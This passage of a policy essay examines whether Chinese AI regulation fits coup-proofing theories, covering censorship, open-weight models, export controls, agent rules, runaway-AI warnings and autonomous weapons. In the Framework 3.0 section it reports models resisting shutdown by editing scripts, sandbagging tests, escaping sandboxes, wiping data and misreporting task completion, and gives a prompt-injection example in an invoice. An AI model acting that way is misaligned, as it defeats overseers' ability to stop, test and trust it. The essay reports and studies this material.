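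Carnegie adds that the censors could relax a little because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a single forbidden answer about Taiwan spreads less than a viral post. The CAC also approved nearly four times as many generative AI services in 2024 as in 2023, although part of the increase must come from more applications.

After DeepSeek's success, Chinese technology looked strong while the economy stayed weak, though the two had previously moved together. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The state still tightened its hold on DeepSeek within months, although Carnegie had expected more control to come as the economy improved. This fits prediction 3, because the foreign lead had just shrunk.

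The events of 2026 fit Prediction 3 less well. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos deeply worried Chinese officials, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. American restrictions also increased. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported a protest by China's commerce ministry in October, and ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) described tighter limits on chips in November. Under Prediction 3, the state should have given its labs more freedom. Instead it restricted their staff, investors and exports, and the CAC was reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' queries to Claude.

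These measures slow labs down by restricting hiring, travel and foreign funding, so a foreign threat can evidently tighten some controls as well as loosen others. That is a problem for the prediction even if the measures are directed at foreigners, since they stop knowledge from leaving China and do not tell a lab what it may build. Washington did something similar in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models. Existing theories of coup-proofing mostly concern armies and rarely cover the risk that a foreign enemy might recruit a regime's own guards.

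### Many labs: a counterweight or industrial policy?

China has not nationalised its leading AI labs, and several of them compete. DeepSeek was raising at least 12 billion dollars in October 2026 with backing from Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). If control were all the regime wanted, it could have taken the labs over, just as it owns the big banks and oil companies.

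A ruler who wanted AI labs to limit one another's power would welcome having several of them. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the term "managed pluralism", which would fit this explanation but would fit ordinary industrial policy equally well. After the national AI plan of 2017, provinces and cities competed to attract companies with subsidies and research parks. Similar local rivalry has also given China many electric-car makers, which are not regarded as political counterweights.

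DeepSeek's history is some evidence against the idea that China's leaders deliberately built it up as a counterweight to other AI companies. It grew out of a hedge fund, and its success seems to have surprised them. Tencent's investment in DeepSeek also counts against the idea, since a ruler who wanted companies to check each other probably would not let one buy into another. China's labs share investors and answer to the same regulator, unlike the rival military forces around Damascus and Baghdad, which had separate commanders.

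Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- The state supports a weaker lab at a loss because one company has become dominant.
- Ministries and the army must divide their AI contracts among several suppliers, and the reason given is the suppliers' reliability.
- Officials use one lab's engineers to audit another's models.
- The state merges the labs once a winner emerges, as it merged its two big train makers in 2015. This would count against a deliberate counterweight.

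The 2021 fine on Alibaba is the closest thing to evidence that China's leadership uses competition as a counterweight to powerful founders, because it punished a company for being too dominant. But competition authorities in Europe and the United States also pursue dominant technology companies. For now, industrial policy is the simpler explanation for the competition, though it may still protect the leadership from any one founder, even if nobody planned it that way.

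### Models that nobody can recall

Releasing a model's weights openly is a good test of coup-proofing, because a ruler who feared losing control of information should dislike it. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back. Users can remove the censorship, and the Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, not a model on somebody's own computer. Yet Chinese state media celebrate open release. In the Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) praise Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) made it the largest open model in the world.

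The size of large open models gives censors some protection, because few dissidents own machines that can run them. Kimi K3, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 2.8 terabytes, about 175 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Smaller open models run on a laptop, but only enthusiasts are likely to install them, and political vetting is strictest for products with large audiences.

Open release may even strengthen the state against the labs. Davidson and colleagues warned that exclusive access to the most capable AI could help someone seize power, and nobody has exclusive access to a published model. A ministry that runs one on its own computers can keep using it if the company closes, quarrels with the government or refuses an order. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) praises open models partly because they prevent technology giants from having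 sole control of AI. That argument is aimed at readers abroad, and there is no good evidence that Party leaders support open models to weaken Chinese companies. Publishing a model would not remove a hidden loyalty, because every downloaded copy would contain it.

The policy became more cautious during 2026. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed only a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a requirement that the most sensitive frontier models stay unpublished or inside China. The officials who met Alibaba and the others also discussed limits on advanced open models. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA*, asked whether this was the end of China's large open models.

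China's commerce ministry said in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Revised Export Catalogue* (2026) that open-source releases would receive automatic licences almost as soon as companies applied. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, or access through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use a model while it stays on the company's own computers). Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would need a licence. The draft catalogue bans exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and restricts exports of AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities.

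Companies already have to register before they export the listed technologies. The announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) requires them to name the recipient, the country, the technology and its use. They must also register when control of a technology passes to a foreign owner, as it might in a sale like that of Manus. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, completed the process within a week, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Have Completed Open-Source Release and Overseas Licensing* (2026). MiniMax's registration also covers some models it has not yet released, according to Cailianshe's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Abroad* (2026).

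Registration gives the ministry advance notice of a release, and officials could later refuse the licence that they now grant automatically. They cannot recall a model that is already public. A government that mainly feared uncontrolled copies, or only wanted to protect its companies' secrets, would have restricted open models first. The draft is easiest to explain as an attempt to spread Chinese technology abroad while holding back a few dangerous abilities.

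Beijing treats AI labs as it treats other industries it considers strategic. The same draft covers 12 solar technologies and 5 in biomedicine, and the travel limits also apply to chipmakers. None of these other industries could use its product to overthrow the Party, which suggests that the controls on AI labs don't come from fear of the labs.

Prediction 2 is therefore right about dependence, but its claim about agents is mostly unproven. A Chinese lab cannot sell itself, raise foreign money or keep its products online without official consent, and officials began to supervise DeepSeek more closely when state bodies rushed to adopt it. But Party committees are too common to show a special fear of AI, and the known state directors sit on the boards of media businesses. Prediction 3 fits the crackdown of 2020 and the treatment of DeepSeek in 2025. It fits the loosening after 2022 less well,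 since the weak economy explains that at least as well, and it fits 2026 badly. None of the controls described here requires anyone to check what a lab's unreleased model can do.

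## Chinese policy on AI escaping human control

Prediction 4 is that a ruling party will work hardest to prevent AI from escaping human control when that would also threaten the state, and will care less about cases that leave its own authority intact. Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control since 2024, and their warnings have become much blunter. Officials can issue warnings without acting on them, so it matters who issued each text and whom it binds.

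| Date | Text | Issued by | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Summary of a national security meeting | The Party's Central National Security Commission | Officials, as a political instruction |
| September 2024 | Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260, under the CAC's guidance | Nobody |
| February 2025 | National emergency plan | The Party's Central Committee and the State Council (the cabinet) | Officials |
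| September 2025 | Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260, under the CAC's guidance | Nobody |
| October 2025 | Cybersecurity Law, new Article 20 | The national legislature | The government, in general terms |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | The CAC, jointly with other bodies | Developers, as policy guidance |
| July 2026 | Speech at the World AI Conference | Xi Jinping | Officials, as the political line |
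| September 2026 | Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, under the CAC's guidance | Nobody |
| Autumn 2026 | Opinion on AI and liability | The Supreme People's Court | Judges |
| November 2026 | Essay in *Qiushi* | The Party's theory journal | Nobody |

### From 2023 to 2025

On 30 May 2023, while the CAC was revising its draft rules for chatbots, Xi chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission, the Party body that coordinates security policy. According to one sentence in the official summary, participants called for both safeguarding political security and improving the security governance of internet data and AI. The summary did not mention systems that act against their operators' wishes. At that point the leadership seems to have thought of AI as an extension of the internet.

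In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting where the Party's Central Committee sets long-term policy, proposed oversight systems to keep AI safe. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that Xi and other top leaders co-edited the official study materials on the plenum's decision. The materials class AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, in which officials should act before harm occurs.

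Two months later the standards committee, TC260, put loss of human control into an official text, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework's purpose was partly diplomatic, to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had announced the year before. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, judged in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* that the framework gave frontier risks substantial treatment.

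In February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council revised the national emergency plan, which tells officials how to prepare for disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics, to include AI security. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, an AI emergency could be either a wave of forged videos or an AI agent out of control in a power grid. Chinese emergency planning has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. Response and recovery depend on the authorities being able to contain the damage, which would be difficult if a system had copied itself to computers abroad. At a Politburo study session that April, Xi asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

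In September 2025, TC260 made its scenario more specific in Framework 2.0. In the new version, AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. TC260 also added a principle of trusted application and preventing loss of control. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, reported by The Straits Times, the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, including "AI breaking loose".

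Framework 2.0 was not binding either. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC was in no hurry to issue further binding rules after those on generative AI, and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. In October 2025, the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law for the first time. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the new Article 20 commits the government to supporting AI research and to improving ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article does not specifically require labs to keep their models controllable.

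Experts inside the system also disagreed about how urgent the danger was. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, which accepted that artificial general intelligence could lead to loss of control. But it ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought this was unlikely to happen in the near term.

### Rules for AI agents

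The first popular AI agent, OpenClaw, drew warnings from Chinese officials early in 2026. It is an open-source program by an Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, that lets a language model operate a user's computer, read email and run commands. Chinese users adopted it eagerly and called using it "raising lobsters", after its logo. In February the industry ministry's vulnerability platform warned that badly configured copies were open to attack, and in March the national computer emergency team warned that the agent could delete files by mistake or follow instructions hidden in a web page.

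The authorities then reportedly told government agencies and state-owned companies, including the biggest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Yet local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi proposed subsidies for businesses that built on it. Private users received warnings but could keep using it.

Prediction 4 fits this pattern well, because the state was strictest where an agent could reach the state's own files and money. Ordinary caution explains the pattern nearly as well. Technology companies in the United States and South Korea, which had no regime to protect, also kept OpenClaw off their staff's work computers. The subsidies point to economic competition as a motive.

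In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour, The Straits Times reports. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

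*As Autonomy Grows, How Can AI Agents Stay Within Safe Limits?* (Li, 2026), a China Youth Daily report, describes an accident that shows what these duties would involve. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, said that a student had asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, a sealed environment for risky experiments. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data. To discover the problem, the developer would need a log showing that the agent had left the sandbox. To intervene and block it, a person or program would have to pause the agent and cancel its access before the deletion. Recovery would require a backup that the agent could not reach.

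The rule giving users the final say would have helped only if the agent had asked the student first. Even then, people who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them. The guidelines therefore touch on passive loss of control, in which people gradually leave decisions to machines, but asking a person to decide does not ensure that they think about the decision.

According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, an opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes providers of software-based generative AI liable for harm only if they are at fault. If an agent corrupts a shop's accounts, for example, the provider is liable only if it did something wrong, such as ignoring a flaw it knew about. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care of its developer and provider relative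 to the user. The court applies a harsher standard to AI with a physical body, such as robots.

This gives developers a financial reason to keep agents under control, whoever the victim is. It counts against a narrow reading of prediction 4, because a court that cared only about the state would not help a shopkeeper. But courts act after the damage is done, and a fault standard is weakest against failures that developers could not have foreseen.

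Chinese specialists are discussing stricter limits. At the computer conference that Li covered, one speaker proposed that an AI system should not be allowed to set its own ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, expand its own resources or widen its own permissions. It could still plan tasks, improve itself and use tools, as long as people approved those four larger steps. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, called for agents to have digital identities that the authorities can recognise, verify and trace. These identities would help engineers find a runaway agent and help the police find whoever sent out an agent to spread forbidden news.

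### Xi's speech and Framework 3.0

On 17 July 2026, in his first appearance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. The premier, Li Qiang, had argued the same at the previous year's conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, but the words carry more weight from Xi. Xi also compared AI to a horse that can run a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day and should run both fast and steadily. A Xinhua commentary added that without reins such a horse could become wild and beyond human command.

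Officials quickly began repeating language from the speech. Framework 3.0, published on 14 September, opens with a sentence that *Qiushi* attributes to Xi's speech, and its preface addresses four questions he had asked, including how humans should live with machines that begin to think. Framework 3.0 and an article that *Qiushi* put on its website in November also use the same long phrase about monitoring, early warning, emergency response and keeping AI under human control. This repetition shows what officials think the leadership wants to hear, but it does not show that each of them has separately concluded that the danger is serious.

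TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. In 2024, TC260 had written about what a future AI might do. It now says that people should watch closely whether the speed and direction of progress outrun human foresight and control.

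A new passage covers models whose behaviour departs from what their developers intended. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. It may also deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 gives three examples from industry reports, without naming the models:

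- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on with the task.
- Some models that recognised a test deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, in order to get a better assessment.
- Some models broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded into real outside systems to raise their scores.

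The example about shutdown resembles an experiment that the American group Palisade Research published in 2025. The researchers gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The example about breaking out probably refers to July 2026, when OpenAI agents intruded into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents had worked out that downloading the answers was quicker than solving the problems, according to Zhang's *When AI Begins to Upgrade Itself, How Can Humans Keep Hold of the Steering Wheel?* (2026). Chinese models can do such things too. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

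AI models that deceive testers are a problem for the Chinese regime as well as for researchers, because Chinese regulation of chatbots relies on tests before launch. A model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well enough to pass, then behave badly in use. TC260 concludes more generally that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable and AI harder to interrupt.

TC260 also lists four kinds of risk specific to agents. A company's bill-paying agent, an invented case, illustrates all of them:

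- **Identity and permissions:** the agent has the right to change suppliers' bank details, which it doesn't need.
- **Planning:** an instruction hidden in an invoice persuades it that its real goal is to pay a different account.
- **Tools:** a currency converter that it relies on sends back false rates.
- **Memory:** it stores the fraudster's account as trusted and pays it again next month.

In most of these cases an outsider attacks the agent, and the agent has no aim of its own. The section on cyberattacks also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack another system, without alerting the victim. An annex on managing the risks of agents takes up nine of the framework's 48 pages. A shorter annex explains how to grade risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. A capable agent that runs a city's water supply would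 presumably rank far above one that sorts holiday photographs.

TC260 is less demanding about catastrophic risks. Its framework gives first priority to promoting AI innovation and development, and for these risks it calls only for active research into guidelines that everyone could accept. It also criticizes foreign governments for using export controls to cut off China's supply of chips and software, which is unrelated to whether a model obeys its operator.

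The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), thinks regulators may follow it when they supervise AI products. The chatbot standard is a precedent for this.

The framework also has little testing to back it up so far. In CCTV News' *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses on These Areas* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, said that China still lacks routine professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Another expert said the intended system would combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May that, in Concordia's monitoring of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety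 against loss of control stagnated.

### The state security minister's list

The day before TC260 published Framework 3.0, the CAC's journal carried an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six major risks of AI and put political security first. He wrote that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He said this was because hostile forces use generative AI to invent political rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in large quantities.

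Cyberattacks are also a prominent concern. Chen cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as evidence that AI can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The other risks Martin reports are espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and alleged monopolies, algorithms that make decisions in "social governance", and AI's effect on military operations.

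Nearly all of these dangers come from people, usually foreigners, who control AI and use it against China or the Party. The list, as Martin reports it, does not include an AI system escaping its operators' control. The closest item is algorithmic decision-making in social governance, the Party's term for managing society at the local level. Leaving such decisions to software would be a passive loss of control. Prediction 4 left open whether a regime would pay attention to its own officials' reliance on AI, and Chen's list suggests that the security services do.

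In the part of the essay that Cowhig translated, Chen presents eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI. He begins with AI's role as a strategic industry and describes innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline. This order suggests that runaway AI is not his main concern.

Chen's job may explain his list as well as the Party's fears do. He heads the Ministry of State Security, which hunts spies and dissidents, so it is natural for him to write about hostile people. TC260's focus on faulty systems likewise fits its membership of engineers, research institutes and companies. Even so, the official most directly responsible for protecting the regime argued that AI threatens it without relying on the idea of runaway AI.

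### What *Qiushi*'s warning signifies

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee, published the essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the name Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival.

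jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects reactions to the essay. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view, with no change of policy behind it. Some Chinese readers also take the term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which would make the warning less dramatic.

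Several facts support Sheehan's reading. *Qiushi* exists to explain the Party's thinking, so its editors are unlikely to have missed a warning of human extinction. On 27 November the journal's website repeated the passage word for word. Qing also described the escape from constraints as already under way, as TC260 did in September.

Similar warnings had already appeared in less authoritative sources. The commentary on the CAC's website mentioned threats to human survival a year earlier, and TC260 listed risks to human survival and development in Framework 3.0. Qing's warning is a single sentence in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Most of the essay is about the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international negotiations, and the countries that Qing accuses of splitting the AI supply chain.

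Qing's remedies are mild for a danger of that size, and he does not ask anyone to slow AI development. *Qiushi*'s article of 27 November, which sets out the third part of the essay, recommends red lines without saying where they should be. It suggests that countries start by cooperating in less sensitive areas, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This is a sensible way to begin diplomacy, but it would do little about a model that might escape human control next year.

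The government's behaviour abroad also weakens the stronger reading. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) recounts that on 14 September, the day TC260 published Framework 3.0, a foreign ministry spokesman sharply criticised an essay on AI safety by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei was also proposing a coordinated slowdown, which the ministry dismissed as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Beijing could fear runaway AI and still suspect that an American proposal to slow down was meant to preserve an American lead. Lim thinks China acknowledges the risks and wants an equal part in writing the standards.

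Chinese labs have not slowed down. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. Two months earlier, TC260 had described that process as something to watch closely. If the leadership regarded Qing's warning as urgent policy, regulators would probably at least ask such labs for a plan. For now, the essay is good evidence that the Party considers the subject respectable, but only weak evidence that it has decided to act on it.

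### Where the concern comes from

Fear of losing power cannot easily explain the content of the warnings, since a party worried about plotters and protesters would have little reason to think of models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests. Researchers had described these dangers first. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power or deceives its developers. Six months later, self-replication and the pursuit of power appeared in Framework 1.0.

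Scientists also had ways to reach officials. Research institutes and companies helped to draft the frameworks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of leading experts set up in 2025. Their advice varies. Ma Xingjun of Fudan University told Zhang that talk of an AI doomsday is exaggerated, since AI is still essentially a tool. But he has seen models change how success was measured and then report that they had finished the task. He wants developers to build safety into a model's basic training and is studying how AI could improve itself safely.

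The scientists' views did not depend on the Party's fears, but those fears probably made officials more willing to listen. The leadership had already classed AI as a matter of national security, and it has long wanted the internet and the army to be controllable. Preventing AI from escaping control extended that familiar idea, whereas letting citizens challenge police algorithms would have required the leadership to give up power. This is a plausible explanation for why loss of human control moved from a technical committee to Xi's speeches within two years, though no published record shows what persuaded him.

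Diplomacy is another motive. Xi spoke to an international audience and promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, newly founded in Shanghai. Calls for human control make China look responsible, especially to poorer countries, and China gives up nothing by making them as long as they are non-binding. But Framework 3.0 goes well beyond what diplomacy requires. A government interested only in its image would be unlikely to publish nine pages on managing agents, or to let an internet regulator official admit on the state broadcaster's news service that routine tests are missing.

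Prediction 4 is only partly right. As predicted, the strictest action against an actual agent protected government offices and state companies, although private firms elsewhere did the same. But official attention has spread well beyond threats to the state, to corrupted memories, wiped computers and compensation for ordinary victims. Under the prediction, the regime should also take firm measures where a runaway system would endanger the Party itself, but there is little sign of these in the published rules. The chatbot standard sets a pass mark of 95 percent for refusing forbidden questions, while no binding rule described here sets a pass mark for obeying a command to shut down. A foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation, which could include such a test.

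## Autonomous weapons and political control of the army

Prediction 5 is that rulers will want weapons that cannot mutiny, and will keep command of them close to the top. The Chinese Communist Party has faced disobedience in its own army. In May 1989, while protesters filled Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian refused an order to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing. A military court sentenced him to five years in prison. The 38th marched under other officers, and its soldiers shot civilians on the way to the square. The leadership could replace Xu, but it might not have survived if several generals had refused together.

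### The appeal of soldiers that cannot refuse

Heather Roff, a researcher on military technology, argued in Duck of Minerva in 2016 that autonomous weapons could help dictators keep power. She starts from a theory of political survival in which leaders stay in office by rewarding the "winning coalition", the people who keep them there. In a dictatorship, these may be a few hundred officers, police chiefs and party bosses. Autonomous weapons linked to cameras and phone records could intimidate the coalition as well as the public, so the leader would need to pay its members less, and the weapons themselves would need no pay.

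Roff considers two objections. The first is that leaders need large bureaucracies, whose staff expect something in return for their support. She replies that every known system of repression has relied on people, so past experience may be a poor guide. The second is that terror rarely works for long. She accepts that people might rise up anyway, but thinks regimes with natural resources or foreign aid could survive and that others would copy them.

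An unsigned reader comment under her essay describes a version that needs much less technology, in which human operators control riot robots remotely. A regime would need fewer operators than police officers, could record everything the operators did, and could keep them unarmed in a few buildings, watched by a handful of armed loyalists. Robots can also absorb attacks without shooting back, so they would create fewer martyrs.

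Political scientist Michael Horowitz raised the same question about autocrats in "Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2016). He warned that a debate centred on wealthy democracies might miss important trends.

Better weapons seem to have helped autocrats in the past. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) compares changes of government between 1820 and 2010 with when independent countries acquired 29 types of weapon, from small arms to combat helicopters. Uprisings contributed to two in three successful democratisations in that period. According to ScienceBlog's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, the annual chance of a democratic transition is now about 1.3 percentage points lower in the best-armed autocracies than in the worst-armed.

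That difference builds up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst-armed autocracies have a 2.3 percent chance of becoming democracies each year and the best-armed have a 1 percent chance. After 30 years, about half of the worst-armed would have become democracies, but only about a quarter of the best-armed.

A ruler may also buy weapons because he expects a revolt, which would distort a simple comparison. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's weapons from those of other countries, giving nearby countries more weight. Sen, Maitra and Cameron repeated the analysis in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun* (2023). The main result held when they gave older weapons less weight and when they left out any one country, decade or region. They were less sure about the prediction method, which works only if neighbours' weapons affect a country's politics solely through that country's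 own weapons. In a simplified check, neighbours' weapons were also associated with the country's income, trade and wars, which might themselves influence democracy.

All 29 weapons in the study need human operators, so a ruler with attack helicopters still has to find pilots who will fire on a crowd. The study therefore shows what happens when a regime needs fewer willing people, and can only suggest what would happen if it needed almost none.

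### Programmers as the new guards

Autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might refuse orders, but they make the ruler depend on whoever writes and updates the software. Davidson and colleagues describe an extreme case in which army drones are secretly loyal to a chief executive.

Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons could make a ruler more likely to lose control of the army. As an illustration, suppose a ruler has ten brigades and plotters need six of them. If each brigade's commander joins the plot with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance that at least six join is about 0.6 percent. Now suppose that all ten brigades consist of machines running the same software, and that someone has a 2 percent chance of seizing control of it. The software is a tenth as likely to be seized as any one commander is to join the plot, yet the ruler is about three times as likely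 to lose the army. The example understates the risk from human commanders, who tend to join a coup they think is succeeding. Using different software in different brigades would restore some protection, but the ruler would have more suppliers to watch.

The ruler's engineers can inspect the software, but they can vouch only for the version they have seen. Drones need frequent updates because enemies keep changing how they jam and shoot them down, and every update is another chance to insert a hidden command. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, add that machine-learning systems are particularly opaque, so their errors are harder to foresee than those of rule-based software.

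A hostile supplier can sabotage the equipment it provides, as happened to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in September 2024. Hezbollah had given its members pagers because it feared that Israel could track their mobile phones. Israeli intelligence had supplied the pagers through front companies, with explosives hidden in the batteries, and detonated them on the same afternoon. Hezbollah had reportedly put some through airport scanners and found nothing.

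A supplier can also affect a war by refusing a request. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to switch on his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet. A ruler who replaced soldiers with one company's drones because soldiers might refuse orders would have to worry that the company might refuse too.

### The always/never problem

Governments have decades of experience restricting who can use nuclear weapons. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described the always/never problem of nuclear command. The weapons must always fire when the legitimate leader orders it, and must never fire otherwise.

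Measures that prevent unauthorized launches usually make retaliation less reliable, and vice versa. A coded lock stops a rogue colonel from launching a missile, but it also stops a loyal colonel if the enemy destroys the capital before anyone sends the code. If the leader gives colonels the codes in advance, they can retaliate after the capital is gone, but any one of them can also start a war.

Feaver later argued that two conditions largely determine how a new nuclear state solves the problem. A state that would have only minutes to respond to an attack tends to give its officers more authority over the weapons, while a government that distrusts its officers tends to keep that authority at the centre. An autocrat who fears a coup should therefore lean towards "never", unless a foreign enemy frightens him more. Three countries whose rulers have relied on the army or a ruling party to hold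 power show the range of solutions.

| | Soviet Union | China | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the warheads | At first the ministry that built them, later a special directorate of the defence ministry | A central depot system, with most warheads traditionally kept apart from the missiles | The Strategic Plans Division, which the army runs |
| Who can order their use | The political leader, through the General Staff | The top Party leadership, through the Central Military Commission | The National Command Authority, formally under the prime minister but dominated by the army |
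| Main pressure to loosen control | Fear of a surprise American strike | New missile silos and faster warning of attack | Short-range weapons meant to stop an Indian invasion |

Western analysts believed that the KGB, the Soviet political police, shared control of nuclear warheads in the early decades. This would have been a typical coup-proofing measure, since officers could not have used the weapons without the cooperation of an organisation that spied on them. But Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who studied the Soviet system, concluded that the General Staff eventually held the launch codes and could physically have used them without the political leader.

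The attempted coup of August 1991 tested the system. The plotters cut off Mikhail Gorbachev's telephones at his holiday home in Crimea, and he lost contact with the officers who carried the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. The defence minister, who had another briefcase, was one of the plotters. The heads of the air force, navy and rocket forces reportedly agreed to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters. Because command was centralised, the plotters had to target only a few people, and the remaining safeguard was that human officers could refuse their orders.

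China has been able to put more weight on preventing unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons because it has promised since 1964 not to use them first. A country that intends only to retaliate can take hours or days to put warheads on missiles. The Party also had reason to fear its own commanders. According to the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai, Defence Minister Lin Biao put the armed forces, including the missile troops, on alert in October 1969 without Mao's prior approval. Storing warheads away from the missiles, under a separate chain of command, limits what a commander could do by giving such an order.

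This separation of warheads from missiles is eroding. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China might have begun to put a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. The US Defense Department has since reported that China probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, and that it is building the ability to launch on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. The leadership would then have minutes to decide, and would have to trust the information it got from officers and computers.

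Pakistan's army guards the country's nuclear weapons and has ruled the country for much of its history. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto complained that the generals kept her out of the nuclear programme. Analysts have long believed that the army stores warheads apart from their delivery systems, and officials describe coded locks and rules against anyone handling a weapon alone. In 2011 Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder reported in *The Atlantic* that the Strategic Plans Division sometimes moved weapons in ordinary vans with little visible protection, because it feared that the United States would locate and seize them. This made the weapons easier to steal. Pakistan's Nasr missile, first tested in 2011 with a range of about 60 kilometres, makes central control harder, because an Indian advance could overrun it before permission to fire arrived.

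### Automatic retaliation

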